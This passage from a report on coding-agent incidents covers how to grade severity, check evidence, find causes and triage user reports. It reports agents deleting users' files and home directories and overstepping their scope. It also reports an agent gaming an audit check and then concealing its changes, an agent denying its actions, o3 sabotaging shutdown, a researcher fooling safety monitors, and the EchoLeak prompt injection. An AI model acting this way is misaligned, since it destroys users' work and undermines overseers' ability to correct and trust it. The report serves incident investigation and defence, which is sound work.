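This incident is negligible or low if graded by outcome, because the user lost some time and perhaps some confidence in the agent, but no code. If graded by potential harm, it is high if the user could have restored the old version and critical if they couldn't. The investigator also has to judge how close the incident came to causing that harm. A user who reads every proposal would probably have rejected this one, but an agent in bypass mode might have carried it out without asking. The agent's statement, written after the mistake was discovered, doesn't help much with this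 judgment.

Al Hasan and Biswas don't explain how their scale treats near misses. They discuss #9551 among incidents with lost features or functionality, although the agent only planned the change. They may therefore have given some weight to potential harm. If they also did this when grading severity, the 326 high and critical incidents include some in which nobody lost anything.

In its *Agent Incident Registry*, the security company Enkrypt AI uses a separate field to mark whether a real party suffered real consequences. When a researcher shows that an agent could cause harm, the registry includes the event but does not count it as realised harm. A near miss in a user's real project would get the same answer in that field, even though it is stronger evidence than a demonstration because nobody set out to provoke it.

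It would be better to give a near miss two grades, one for actual damage and one for potential damage. Actual damage matters most to anyone adding up losses or deciding on compensation, but potential damage is more useful to someone trying to prevent the next incident, since the user may have avoided a disaster only by happening to commit their code beforehand.

### Meta's Sev 1 incident

Companies also grade incidents on internal scales, which outsiders usually see only when a story gets into the press. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* relays a report by The Information about an incident in March 2026. A Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer there without authorisation. An employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours, unauthorised employees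 could access systems with sensitive company and user data.

Meta classified this as Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale for security incidents. On the scale that Al Hasan and Biswas use, 1 means negligible, so the number is easy to misread. A Meta spokesperson told The Information that nobody had misused user data, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. A scale that counted only proven losses would therefore grade the incident low. A security team has good reason to count exposure too, because exposure is itself a failure of its controls and the team can seldom be certain that nobody copied anything.

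The Sev 1 grade also covers the whole chain of events, not just the agent's behaviour. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that, according to an employee, other security issues contributed to the severity. The agent posted an answer without authorisation, though The Decoder notes that the answer was labelled as AI-generated. An employee then acted on it, and the company's systems allowed the resulting change to expose data. The same post would have been a minor nuisance if the employee had checked the advice first.

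An outside database can copy such a grade without being able to check it. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) records Meta's label, while the OECD's own system only distinguishes incidents from hazards. The entry also attributes the event to "Meta's OpenClaw and other AI agents", which looks like a mix-up of two stories. The Decoder identifies OpenClaw as the agent in an earlier episode, when Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, reported that it had deleted her emails against clear instructions and ignored her commands to stop.

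The email episode would get a modest grade on most harm scales because it affected one person's inbox. But an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop is worrying even if the emails had little value.

### METR's tiers of overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It grades each case separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions).

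Overreach and deception are each graded in four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks incidents of overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and incidents of deception by how hard they would have been to discover reliably.

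These grades do not directly measure damage. An agent could hide a harmless shortcut so well that it scored high for deception, while the $2,400 database would probably not qualify for the catalogue, since nothing indicates that the agent knew it was acting against the user's wishes. The OpenClaw episode is hard to grade because it also depends on what the agent knew. If the agent read the commands to stop and carried on, the episode might belong near the top for overreach, but if it received them only after finishing, it did not resist anything. An investigator would need the transcript to know which happened.

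METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. This is reassuring for a company with a monitoring team, but someone running an agent on a laptop may have no monitoring except their own reading of the screen, and the agents in those five incidents could have fooled them.

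These numbers can't be compared with the shares of severe incidents in user reports. METR took 18 cases from its own capability evaluations, in which it had identified more than 100 solutions as cheating. It chose the cases it found most interesting after a quick review of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. The catalogue therefore depends heavily on what developers noticed and chose to disclose, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents.

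Claude Opus 4.7 does the fine grading, and seven of the incidents come from its own system card. It can't move an incident to another tier, which limits the effect of any bias, but a second model or a human grader would be a sensible check on the order within each tier.

The catalogue measures oversight because METR wants to know how close agents have come to setting up a rogue deployment, in which an agent operates outside its developer's control. METR highlights incidents that approached what a minimal rogue deployment would require, but judges that building one that could withstand a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities it has observed. Such a grade doesn't help a user who has lost a project, but a developer deciding which safeguards to add could learn more from it than from the value of the lost files.

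Some incident scores don't measure severity. *Scheming in the wild*, which defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, scores each report out of 9 for how clear the evidence of scheming is, and counts it as an incident if it scores at least 5. A complete transcript of an agent lying about a trivial edit could therefore score higher than a blurred screenshot of an agent wiping a database.

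### How consistently people and models assign severity

Software developers had trouble agreeing on severity long before AI agents. *On the unreliability of bug severity data* (Tian, Ali and colleagues, 2016) examined duplicate bug reports from OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse. About 51% of the duplicate reports had inconsistent severity labels, even though duplicates describe the same fault. This evidence is old and concerns ordinary software, and some of the disagreement may be justified, because a crash that delays one person by an hour may delay another by a week. It is still a reason not to treat a severity label as a property of the fault.

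For the 547 incidents, Al Hasan and Biswas report coder agreement only on the validation sets for their categories and give no separate figure for severity. The near-perfect kappas from those sets don't show that coders agreed on severity, because two people may agree completely that an agent destroyed files and still disagree on whether the loss was high or critical.

Ordinary kappa would also be a crude measure for this, because it treats a disagreement between high and critical as no better than one between negligible and critical. Weighted kappa takes the distance between grades into account:

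κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that the first grader puts at level i and the second at level j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ is often (i − j)², so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A claim like "nearly 60% are high or critical" depends only on the boundary between medium and high, so researchers should also report how often graders agree on which side of it an incident falls.

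Language models can grade thousands of reports, but there is little evidence of how well they do it. In April 2025 Mylius described a test of the tool behind the MIT tracker, which used the latest Claude Sonnet at the time. Spot checks suggested that the model's harm rating was one or two points away from a human's in about 20% of incidents, on a five-point scale where two points separate medium from critical. A few ratings differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. The model and human disagreed more often on harms that depend on the wording of a report than on harms with numbers attached. Mylius calls these checks preliminary and does not say how many incidents they covered. Newer models may do better.

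His tool also grades severity in a separate step. The model first summarises the incident and lists the harms. The second request contains only that structured list, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong grades. User reports are full of such commentary. Issue #6787, which reported the 3,421 deleted lines, is titled "AI Assistant Catastrophic Project Destruction", and a model that reads the title before the facts may be more likely to choose the top level. The Codex guide doesn't mention whether the classifier for rewardhacking.org had any protection against this.

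Even without such bias, classification errors can raise the published share of severe incidents, because more reports belong in the milder levels. Suppose the true shares of minor and significant reports were 38.1% and 17.1%, and the classifier put 10% of the minor reports one level too high and 10% of the significant ones one level too low. It would move 3.8% of all reports up and only 1.7% down, so the published share for the top two levels would be 22.6% instead of 20.5%.

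## How a single report is checked

A severity grade depends on what happened, and a user can be wrong about that. The user may blame the assistant for something another program did, or believe that work is gone when a copy still exists. To check a report, an investigator has to establish the sequence of events, obtain the transcript and system logs, identify the exact model and version, try to reproduce the behaviour, look for other explanations and assign a cause. Public threads often end before anyone assigns a cause because the user stops replying or never had the logs.

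### From a claim to a cause

The order of events can immediately rule out the assistant as the cause, as it seems to have in the July 2026 case from the Cursor forum, where the files went blank before the agent's first turn. Few users remember exact times, so the editor's file history and Git's reflog (a local list of the commits a branch has pointed to) are better sources than memory.

Timing is less helpful if the agent was working when the loss occurred. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor's staff replied that an internal operation of the editor appeared to have run the commands, which would make this a software bug. They expected the changes to be recoverable, since `git stash` sets work aside instead of deleting it. Their diagnosis was provisional, and they asked to see the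 stash entry to find the trigger. If they were right, the report's title would lead readers to overestimate the damage.

The investigator also needs the exact versions of the model and the scaffolding. A test on the current release may not reproduce the fault if the developer has already fixed it.

Logs can connect a fault to a process without proving that the process caused it. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, a user supplied the editor's main log, which showed a background process restarting about every five minutes. This matched the timing of the rewrites, but the log had no clear sign of the window reload that the person helping the user suspected. The restarts might have caused the rewrites, or something else might have caused both.

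Other explanations include a synchronisation program, a colleague, a second agent in the same folder or the user's own scripts. An investigator can test these by stopping one at a time and checking whether the behaviour continues.

### Grades of evidence

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
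| The user's narrative | What the user wanted and noticed | The user may misremember, or present a guess about the cause as fact |
| Screenshot | What was on the screen at one moment | It can leave out an earlier instruction or approval |
| Full transcript | The instructions, the agent's tool calls and the results it received | It doesn't cover other programs on the machine |
| Independent system log | What changed and when | It may not identify the program responsible |
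| Reproduction | That certain conditions produce the behaviour | It may repeat the damage without testing the suspected cause |

A log is independent if the agent can't write to it and a different program produces it. The ranking is only a rough guide, because each kind of evidence can prove different things. A system log can prove that a folder disappeared at 14:05, but the investigator needs the transcript to find out whether the user had asked for that. A reproduction proves that the behaviour is possible, but not that it happened to this user.

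### The repository that reset every ten minutes

A March 2026 report about Claude Code included several kinds of strong evidence but was wrong about which program was at fault. On 29 March, mthwsjc_ (2026) posted issue #40710 from Claude Code's tracker to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. According to the issue, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard origin/main` on the user's project every ten minutes. This command makes the tracked files match the server's copy of the project and discards uncommitted changes to them.

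The next day, *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated the claim as fact and called the evidence thorough. The reflog had more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals. The user had changed a file, waited for the timer and watched the change disappear. A file monitor had recorded Git's lock files appearing at each reset. The user had looked for other programs using the repository and found only Claude Code, whose compiled code contained functions for fetching from the server.

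One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the user had checked for Git processes every 0.1 seconds, which could miss a faster command. Another, Jarred, had investigated and wrote that Claude Code had no code of its own that ran this reset. Jarred suspected that the user had asked Claude to repeat a task every ten minutes.

That guess was also wrong. Within about half a day of the Hacker News post, the user who filed the issue had found the cause and posted it in the issue thread. The resets came not from Claude Code but from a separate tool that the user had built and was running locally for testing. When the tool's configuration pointed at a working folder, it reset that folder to match the server each time it checked for updates.

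The user had described the damage accurately. The reflog entries were real and the test worked every time, but only because the other tool was always running. Closing Claude Code for more than ten minutes would have shown that the resets continued without it. The user could also have replaced the `git` command with a small program that recorded each call before passing it on, as a commenter suggested.

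Bob also treated missing evidence as support for a theory. The user had found no separate Git process, and Bob took this as a sign that Claude Code was using a built-in Git library, but the absence was equally consistent with a monitor that had missed the process. Bob told readers that a bug in the user's code was not to blame.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

If the evidence shows that the assistant took the action, the investigator still has to explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. The paper sorts the causes into three groups.

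System factors come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same from one session to the next. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had in a particular session. For example, the user's request may have been ambiguous, or the agent may have had more access than it needed.

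Cognitive errors are the closest to the incident. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use these terms for visible faults in an agent's behavior, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

An investigator could apply the framework to a deletion case from the Cursor forum. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, James_Prejsnar reported that helper agents working in parallel had overwritten uncommitted work, and complained that the attempt to recover it involved destructive Git commands. Staff warned that Git usually can't restore work removed by `git reset --hard` or by `git clean`, which deletes files Git isn't tracking. The lost work included files the user had never committed.

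The table lists possible causes, none of them established, with the records that could test each one.

| Group | Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding let several helpers edit the same folder at once | A log of which helper wrote each file, and when |
| System | The standing instructions encouraged the agent to restore a clean folder after an error | The system prompt for that version |
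| Contextual | The user didn't mention the uncommitted files | The user's prompts |
| Contextual | The agent could run `git clean` without approval | The permission settings |
| Cognitive: observation | The agent didn't check for uncommitted files | The tool calls before the deletion |
| Cognitive: understanding | It saw the files but took them for the helpers' leftovers | The reasoning it wrote at the time |
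| Cognitive: decision-making | It recognised the user's work but chose a command that would delete it | The same reasoning, and the command |
| Cognitive: action | It planned to clean one folder but ran the command on the whole project | The exact command and the folder it ran in |

Several of these causes could apply at once, and they need different fixes. The developer could give each helper its own copy of the project, require approval for `git clean`, or train the model to check for uncommitted work. Staff also suggested that the user try to recover the files from the editor's Timeline, which keeps snapshots outside Git. Those snapshots could also show what the files contained and when they changed.

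Ordinary users can't supply most of the records in the table. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model and system version, basic details of the tools, and the activity log with sensitive material removed. They also ask for settings that affect whether the incident can be reproduced, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Developers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of both the model and the scaffolding, and a record of changes to each version. They should also be able to tell an investigator how the agent got access to a tool and what state the tool was in before and after the incident. The user may be the only one who knows other facts, such as which libraries were installed, so developers could ask for those when the incident occurs.

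Without such records, an investigator can be unable to tell which of several very different explanations is right. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding instructions in an email. The public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a trusted request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better records don't guarantee an answer. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI could only suggest that several apparently beneficial changes had together caused the problem.

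For the most serious incidents, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They would ask what training or deployment conditions produced the behaviour and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A user who has lost a folder is unlikely to get an inquiry on this scale, but a developer could ask similar questions if many users reported the same behaviour.

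### Separating the model from the scaffolding

Ezell and colleagues put both training and scaffolding under system factors, although different teams usually fix problems with each. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate the two in 15 of their 547 incidents, and attributed nine to the model and six to the scaffolding. Even if those 15 were a random sample, the model's true share could be from about 32% to 84%.

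Their collection also overrepresents failures caused by the model, because it leaves out the agent frameworks. Zhang and colleagues included software bugs of every kind and traced only 6% to 10% of them to the model. The two results are compatible, since one covers safety failures and the other bugs in general, but neither is a good basis for guessing what was at fault in a particular case.

Labeling each incident as either a model fault or a scaffolding fault also hides incidents that needed both. If a model writes a command that deletes a folder and the scaffolding fails to show a required prompt, fixing either fault might have saved the folder. Asking which changes would have prevented the loss is more useful than blaming only one part.

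The best evidence is the exact text that the scaffolding sent to the model. If that text still contained the instruction that the model didn't follow, the model was at least partly at fault. Public reports rarely include that text.

Investigators can also run the same task with a different model in the same scaffolding, and then with the original model in different scaffolding. Each combination needs more than one run because the behaviour may not appear every time.

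### Confessions

Users often quote an assistant's admission of fault as proof, and issues #9551 and #7268 both contain one. These admissions are weak evidence of what caused the incident, because the model writes them afterwards from the text of the conversation, which by then usually includes the user's accusation. It can't replay the computation that produced the earlier command, so its explanation may be little more than a plausible reading of the transcript.

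Models also tend to accept a user's premise. If the user whose repository kept resetting had asked Claude why it was deleting files, Claude might well have apologised for something it hadn't done.

An agent's denials are no more reliable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that denied what it had done when its user asked directly. OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfactory explanation for this behaviour.

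An assistant can also mislead by leaving things out. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an agent had to audit some transactions and pass an automatic check. The check failed because the audit had found too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000 and edited the total in the report by hand. It later fixed a real bug in the audit script but never restored the threshold. When asked whether it had completed the task, it said yes without mentioning any of these changes, and it declined to share details when asked how. The investigators could reconstruct what happened because they had a log of every command.

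Researchers have also measured how often models disclose what influenced an answer. In experiments summarised in FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*, models received hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. An omission doesn't prove an attempt to hide anything, though FoxxeLabs takes these results as evidence that models routinely hide their reasoning. The experiments used older models and didn't test explanations of deleted files, but they are still a good reason not to assume that a model's account is complete.

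Reasoning that a model writes during the task is more useful than an explanation it gives later, because it comes before the user's accusation and may contain a plan. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study of whether 13 models could change their written reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of attempts, depending on the model. This suggests that those models would have trouble disguising their reasoning on purpose, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was accurate.

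A METR exercise inside Anthropic gives another reason to keep this reasoning. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing the part of an AI model disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An agent's written plans could expose it in the same way. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces a model's actions.

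An assistant's confession can still give an investigator a specific claim to check. If the assistant says it ran `git clean` in the wrong folder, the investigator can check the command log to see whether it did.

### When nobody can reproduce the behaviour

A failed reproduction doesn't refute a report about a system that behaves differently from run to run. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is:

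P(no occurrence) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Turtayev and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. At that rate, an investigator who tried ten times would have about a 48% chance of seeing no sabotage, and would need 42 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If ten runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

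Failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour are some evidence against a report. Suppose an investigator thinks a report is as likely to be true as false, and expects to see the behaviour in 7% of runs if it is true. After ten runs without it, the probability that the report is true falls from 50% to about 33%. The drop should be smaller if the test conditions differ from the original session. For example, the user may have been working for hours in a project full of old files, while the investigator starts with a short prompt and an empty folder.

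If a complete transcript and an independent log already show the deletion, failed attempts to reproduce it give little reason to doubt that it happened. They mainly show that the deletion is rare or depends on conditions the investigator hasn't recreated. With the full transcript and a copy of the files, the investigator can restart the session many times from just before the deletion, which is usually a better test than starting again from the first prompt.

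### What the Misalignment Bounty selected

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour by AI agents, required entries to its Misalignment Bounty to be reproducible. From 5 August to 9 September 2025, it invited people to submit examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Each entry had to include a prompt, a description and a container (a packaged computing environment that Palisade could run itself). Palisade ran the entries with an agent based on o3, used a language model to search the logs for genuine misalignment, and then had people review all the examples. It received 295 submissions and awarded nine of them prizes of $250 to $1,000.

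Palisade avoided several problems with user reports because it had the exact prompt and files and didn't have to rely on the submitter's account of what the agent did. It also published the dataset of submissions so that others could repeat the tests or change the prompts.

Palisade chose the winning 3% of entries using eight criteria, including viral potential, novelty, a threat that non-experts could grasp and a scenario that could be explained in two or three sentences. The other 97% were not necessarily false or impossible to reproduce. For example, a perfectly reproducible case of an agent ignoring a formatting rule would probably have lost.

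The requirement also changes what people submit. Entrants could keep adjusting a scenario until the agent misbehaved, which Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge is different from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. Some winning prompts contained suggestive wording, and in one winning entry a script played a second agent that urged the tested agent to release it. Palisade didn't vary the prompts to test how much such details mattered. Someone whose project vanished once during a long session could hardly have entered, even with a complete log.

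### Missing and altered records

Investigators can lose evidence by starting late. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The user who discovered a $2,400 cloud bill after six months would probably have been too late to recover a log kept for 30 days. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. Keeping these logs takes up storage and puts privacy at risk, since they may contain passwords or personal information.

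An agent may also alter the evidence. In the entry that won the Misalignment Bounty's top prize, the agent had to solve a puzzle by hand, but wrote a program to generate all 255 moves. The game detected this, declared the puzzle invalid and created a file named `.cheating_detected`, which the agent then tried to delete. It may have been trying to make the game work again, not to hide the cheating. Anyone who relied on that file alone could have missed the cheating, but the execution log still showed the command.

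On 6 October 2026, METR warned in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. None of the agents in METR's earlier catalogue of 44 incidents had effectively erased evidence from the logs, so investigators shouldn't assume a cover-up whenever a record is missing. The developer may have deleted it on schedule, or the product may never have saved it.

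An agent that runs on a user's own computer with the user's full access to files may be able to change the transcript stored there, so a copy on a server that the agent can't write to is safer. If the two copies differ, the investigator should preserve both before asking the agent to explain the difference.

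## What developers do with user reports

Developers of popular coding agents receive far more reports than they can investigate thoroughly. GitHub numbers the issues in each repository in sequence, so the numbers and dates of issues give a rough idea of the volume. On the Claude Code tracker, #8549 dates from 30 September 2025 and #12637, which Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes, from 28 November. The numbers rose by about 69 a day between those dates, and by about 232 a day from then until #40710 appeared at the end of March 2026. Not all of these were reports, because pull requests (proposed code changes) use the same sequence. Even so, spending five minutes on each of 232 reports would take more than nineteen hours a day.

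### Triage on a public tracker

Software can do some of the sorting from the answers on the form. In issue #59060 on the Codex tracker, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger complained about an agent running GPT-6 Sol and put the cost at more than $10,000. The form first asked for the Codex version, subscription, model, platform and terminal, and a script could easily turn those answers into labels. But lasertiger put the cost in the title, so a person or a language model has to read the title before anyone can rank the report by harm.

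Developers next look for duplicates. In 2025 Anthropic used a script on the Claude Code tracker that compared new issues with older ones and posted links to likely matches. If nobody objected within three days, the script closed the new issue. Merging real duplicates collects the evidence in one thread, but reports of the same damage can have different causes. The table compares four cases in which an agent deleted all or part of a user's home directory, the folder that holds most of a person's files. Docker describes the first, Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of the second, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* summarises the third, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* covers the fourth.

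| Case | How the agent reportedly came to delete the files |
|---|---|
| Claude Code issue #12637, November 2025 | It had created a folder named `~` by mistake and tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the home directory |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | It added `~/` to the end of a list of folders to delete |
| Matt Shumer, Codex, July 2026 | A helper agent got the value of `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, wrong |
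| Sebastien Guillemot, Claude, 2026 | It reused a variable name from a safety test in the cleanup that followed |

The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Quotation marks around the `~` would have protected the home directory in the first two cases but not in the other two. A script that grouped these reports by the damage they describe might merge all four, and a developer who then fixed one cause could close the rest by mistake.

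Users also group unlike cases themselves. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user reported that files had disappeared from a project, the desktop and other folders on 7 March while GPT-5.4 had full access to the computer. A Mac user later added a case to the discussion, but in that case the agent may have done nothing wrong. The Mac user's Documents folder had been emptied, but the session log contained no command that would have emptied it. The Trash had changed at 17:38:12, five seconds before the app started its first thread. The user suspected that the app's own setup had caused the loss and offered to send OpenAI the full log privately.

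Staff often have to ask for such logs, and sometimes the evidence lets them reject the user's explanation. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit contributed to deletion*, a user suspected that settings left behind by Cursor had led another program, OMP, to delete a workspace. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that OMP had run the deletion command itself and that Cursor never used the temporary folder in question.

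If the reporter doesn't reply, the thread often closes automatically, as the November 2025 thread on Cursor's forum did. GitHub offers maintainers a tool that by default marks an issue as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later. Maintainers have good reasons to use it, since many old reports concern versions that few people still run, and the people who filed them can no longer supply logs. But users can fairly object that nobody has fixed the problem, and the reporter may have answered every question and be waiting for the developer. Reports of rare failures are especially likely to become inactive, because few other users have anything to add.

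A closed issue may have been fixed, identified as a duplicate, or closed only because it was old. GitHub lets maintainers record whether they closed an issue as completed, as a duplicate, or as not planned, and anyone measuring how well a team responds should check those reasons before using the share of closed issues.

Some reports skip the queue because a staff member escalates them, as happened in the November Cursor thread. A complaint can also get attention because many people see it on social media.

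### Matt Shumer's home directory

On 10 July 2026, Matt Shumer, who invests in AI companies, reported that an agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. According to the AI Incident Database, he was using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Ultra mode, which gives the agent a lot of autonomy. During a cleanup task, a helper agent that was supposed to review the work ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, and it had deleted many files by the time Shumer stopped it.

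Other developers had similar complaints. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one from Joey Kudish, who wrote that the model had completed his task correctly and then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. The model passed a wrong or incomplete path to a helper agent, which began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups and recovered.

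Bruno Lemos lost data from a live database after asking an AI agent for sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran the project's test suite and then a cleanup that emptied the users table. The project's test settings pointed to the live database, so a person who ran the same tests and cleanup would presumably have emptied the table too. The settings were part of the problem, but Lemos hadn't asked the agent to run the tests.

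OpenAI responded publicly within a week of Shumer's report. Willison (2026) quotes a 16 July statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, saying that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". It found that the deletions happened most often when Codex had full access and ran without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what it can reach) or automatic review. The model would try to change `$HOME` to point to a temporary folder and then delete the real home directory by mistake.

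Sottiaux's explanation is plausible because programmers often point `$HOME` to a temporary folder to test a program without touching their own files, then delete that folder. If the redirect applies to only one command and the cleanup runs as another, `$HOME` in the cleanup still refers to the real home folder. Shumer's account fits this explanation well, but the statement doesn't establish that this exact sequence happened on his computer.

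The explanation doesn't fit Lemos's case. The agent changed his database through a connection set up in the project, so protecting the home directory would not have saved his data. Sottiaux wrote only that the `$HOME` mistake was the most common pattern, so OpenAI may have found others.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said it was updating its developer documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards, and it promised a post-mortem. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but agreed that they shouldn't happen even in full access mode. That is fairer than blaming users for accepting the risk, since none of them had asked for their files to be deleted.

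OpenAI already knew about the general problem. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 reports that in agentic coding tests the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the rates were low. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said instructions to be especially persistent made the behaviour worse. The user reports helped OpenAI find a specific mistake it could guard against, which a general rate of overstepping would not have identified.

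Users had also complained about earlier models. In the Windows thread, another user had told Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project and lost about 700 GB from across the computer. The user accepted part of the blame for giving the agent full access, but suggested safeguards for deletions in particular directories. Sottiaux's statement is about GPT-5.6 on systems that use `$HOME`, so it doesn't explain these Windows deletions, which may have had a different cause.

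### Blocked commands in Claude Code

In version 2.1.183 of Claude Code, Anthropic changed auto mode to block several destructive Git commands unless the user has asked to discard local work. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) dates the release to June. The release notes list `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop`, all of which can destroy work that the user has not committed or has set aside. Auto mode also blocks the agent from rewriting the latest commit with `git commit --amend` if the agent didn't make that commit in the same session.

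Anthropic didn't explain in the notes why it made the change, or mention any user report. Issue #40710, the widely read complaint about `git reset --hard`, seems an unlikely reason, because the user had found that another program was running the command. The agent in the November 2025 Cursor report used a command much like one on the list, but in a competitor's product. Anthropic may have had reports of its own, or its engineers may have seen the danger without any.

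Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* describes another change, in releases from around 7 or 8 July 2026. In these versions, auto mode asks the user before running `rm -rf` with a variable whose value it can't determine. Anthropic released this rule two or three days before Shumer lost his files, and he was using OpenAI's product, so his loss didn't prompt the rule, though it would be easy to assume it did.

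The same releases block auto mode from tampering with session transcripts, which removes one way for an agent to damage the evidence.

A block on particular commands can't cover every way to delete a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that an agent can use Python's `shutil` library instead of `rm`. The rule about variables also wouldn't obviously apply to the November and December 2025 cases, because those commands contained `~`, not a variable. Auto mode also uses a second model to review commands, so it doesn't depend on these rules alone.

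Guillemot's case shows that testing a safeguard can cause damage. He wanted a script to clean up the temporary folders that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets such as the home directory. The script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the cleanup after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other records.

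Before the test, Anthropic's software had flagged the script as risky and switched the session from the Fable model to Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switches contributed to the mistake. That is possible, but nobody reran the session with Fable, and a stronger model can also make the mistake of reusing a variable.

### Anthropic's internal incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. Among the examples it has published, one agent deleted remote Git branches after misunderstanding an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. In March 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of automatic command review. Anthropic says it tuned the reviewing model to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples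 of both from internal testing.

Auto mode has more than twenty default rules about what to block, and several closely match published incidents. One agent searched configuration files for other access tokens after it hit an authorisation error, and the rules forbid scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Another agent retried a failed deployment with a flag that skipped the safety check, and the rules forbid skipping safeguards on shared infrastructure. Anthropic presents these incidents as examples of what the system should block, but doesn't claim that each one led to a rule.

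The reviewing model checks commands in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags a command, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action.

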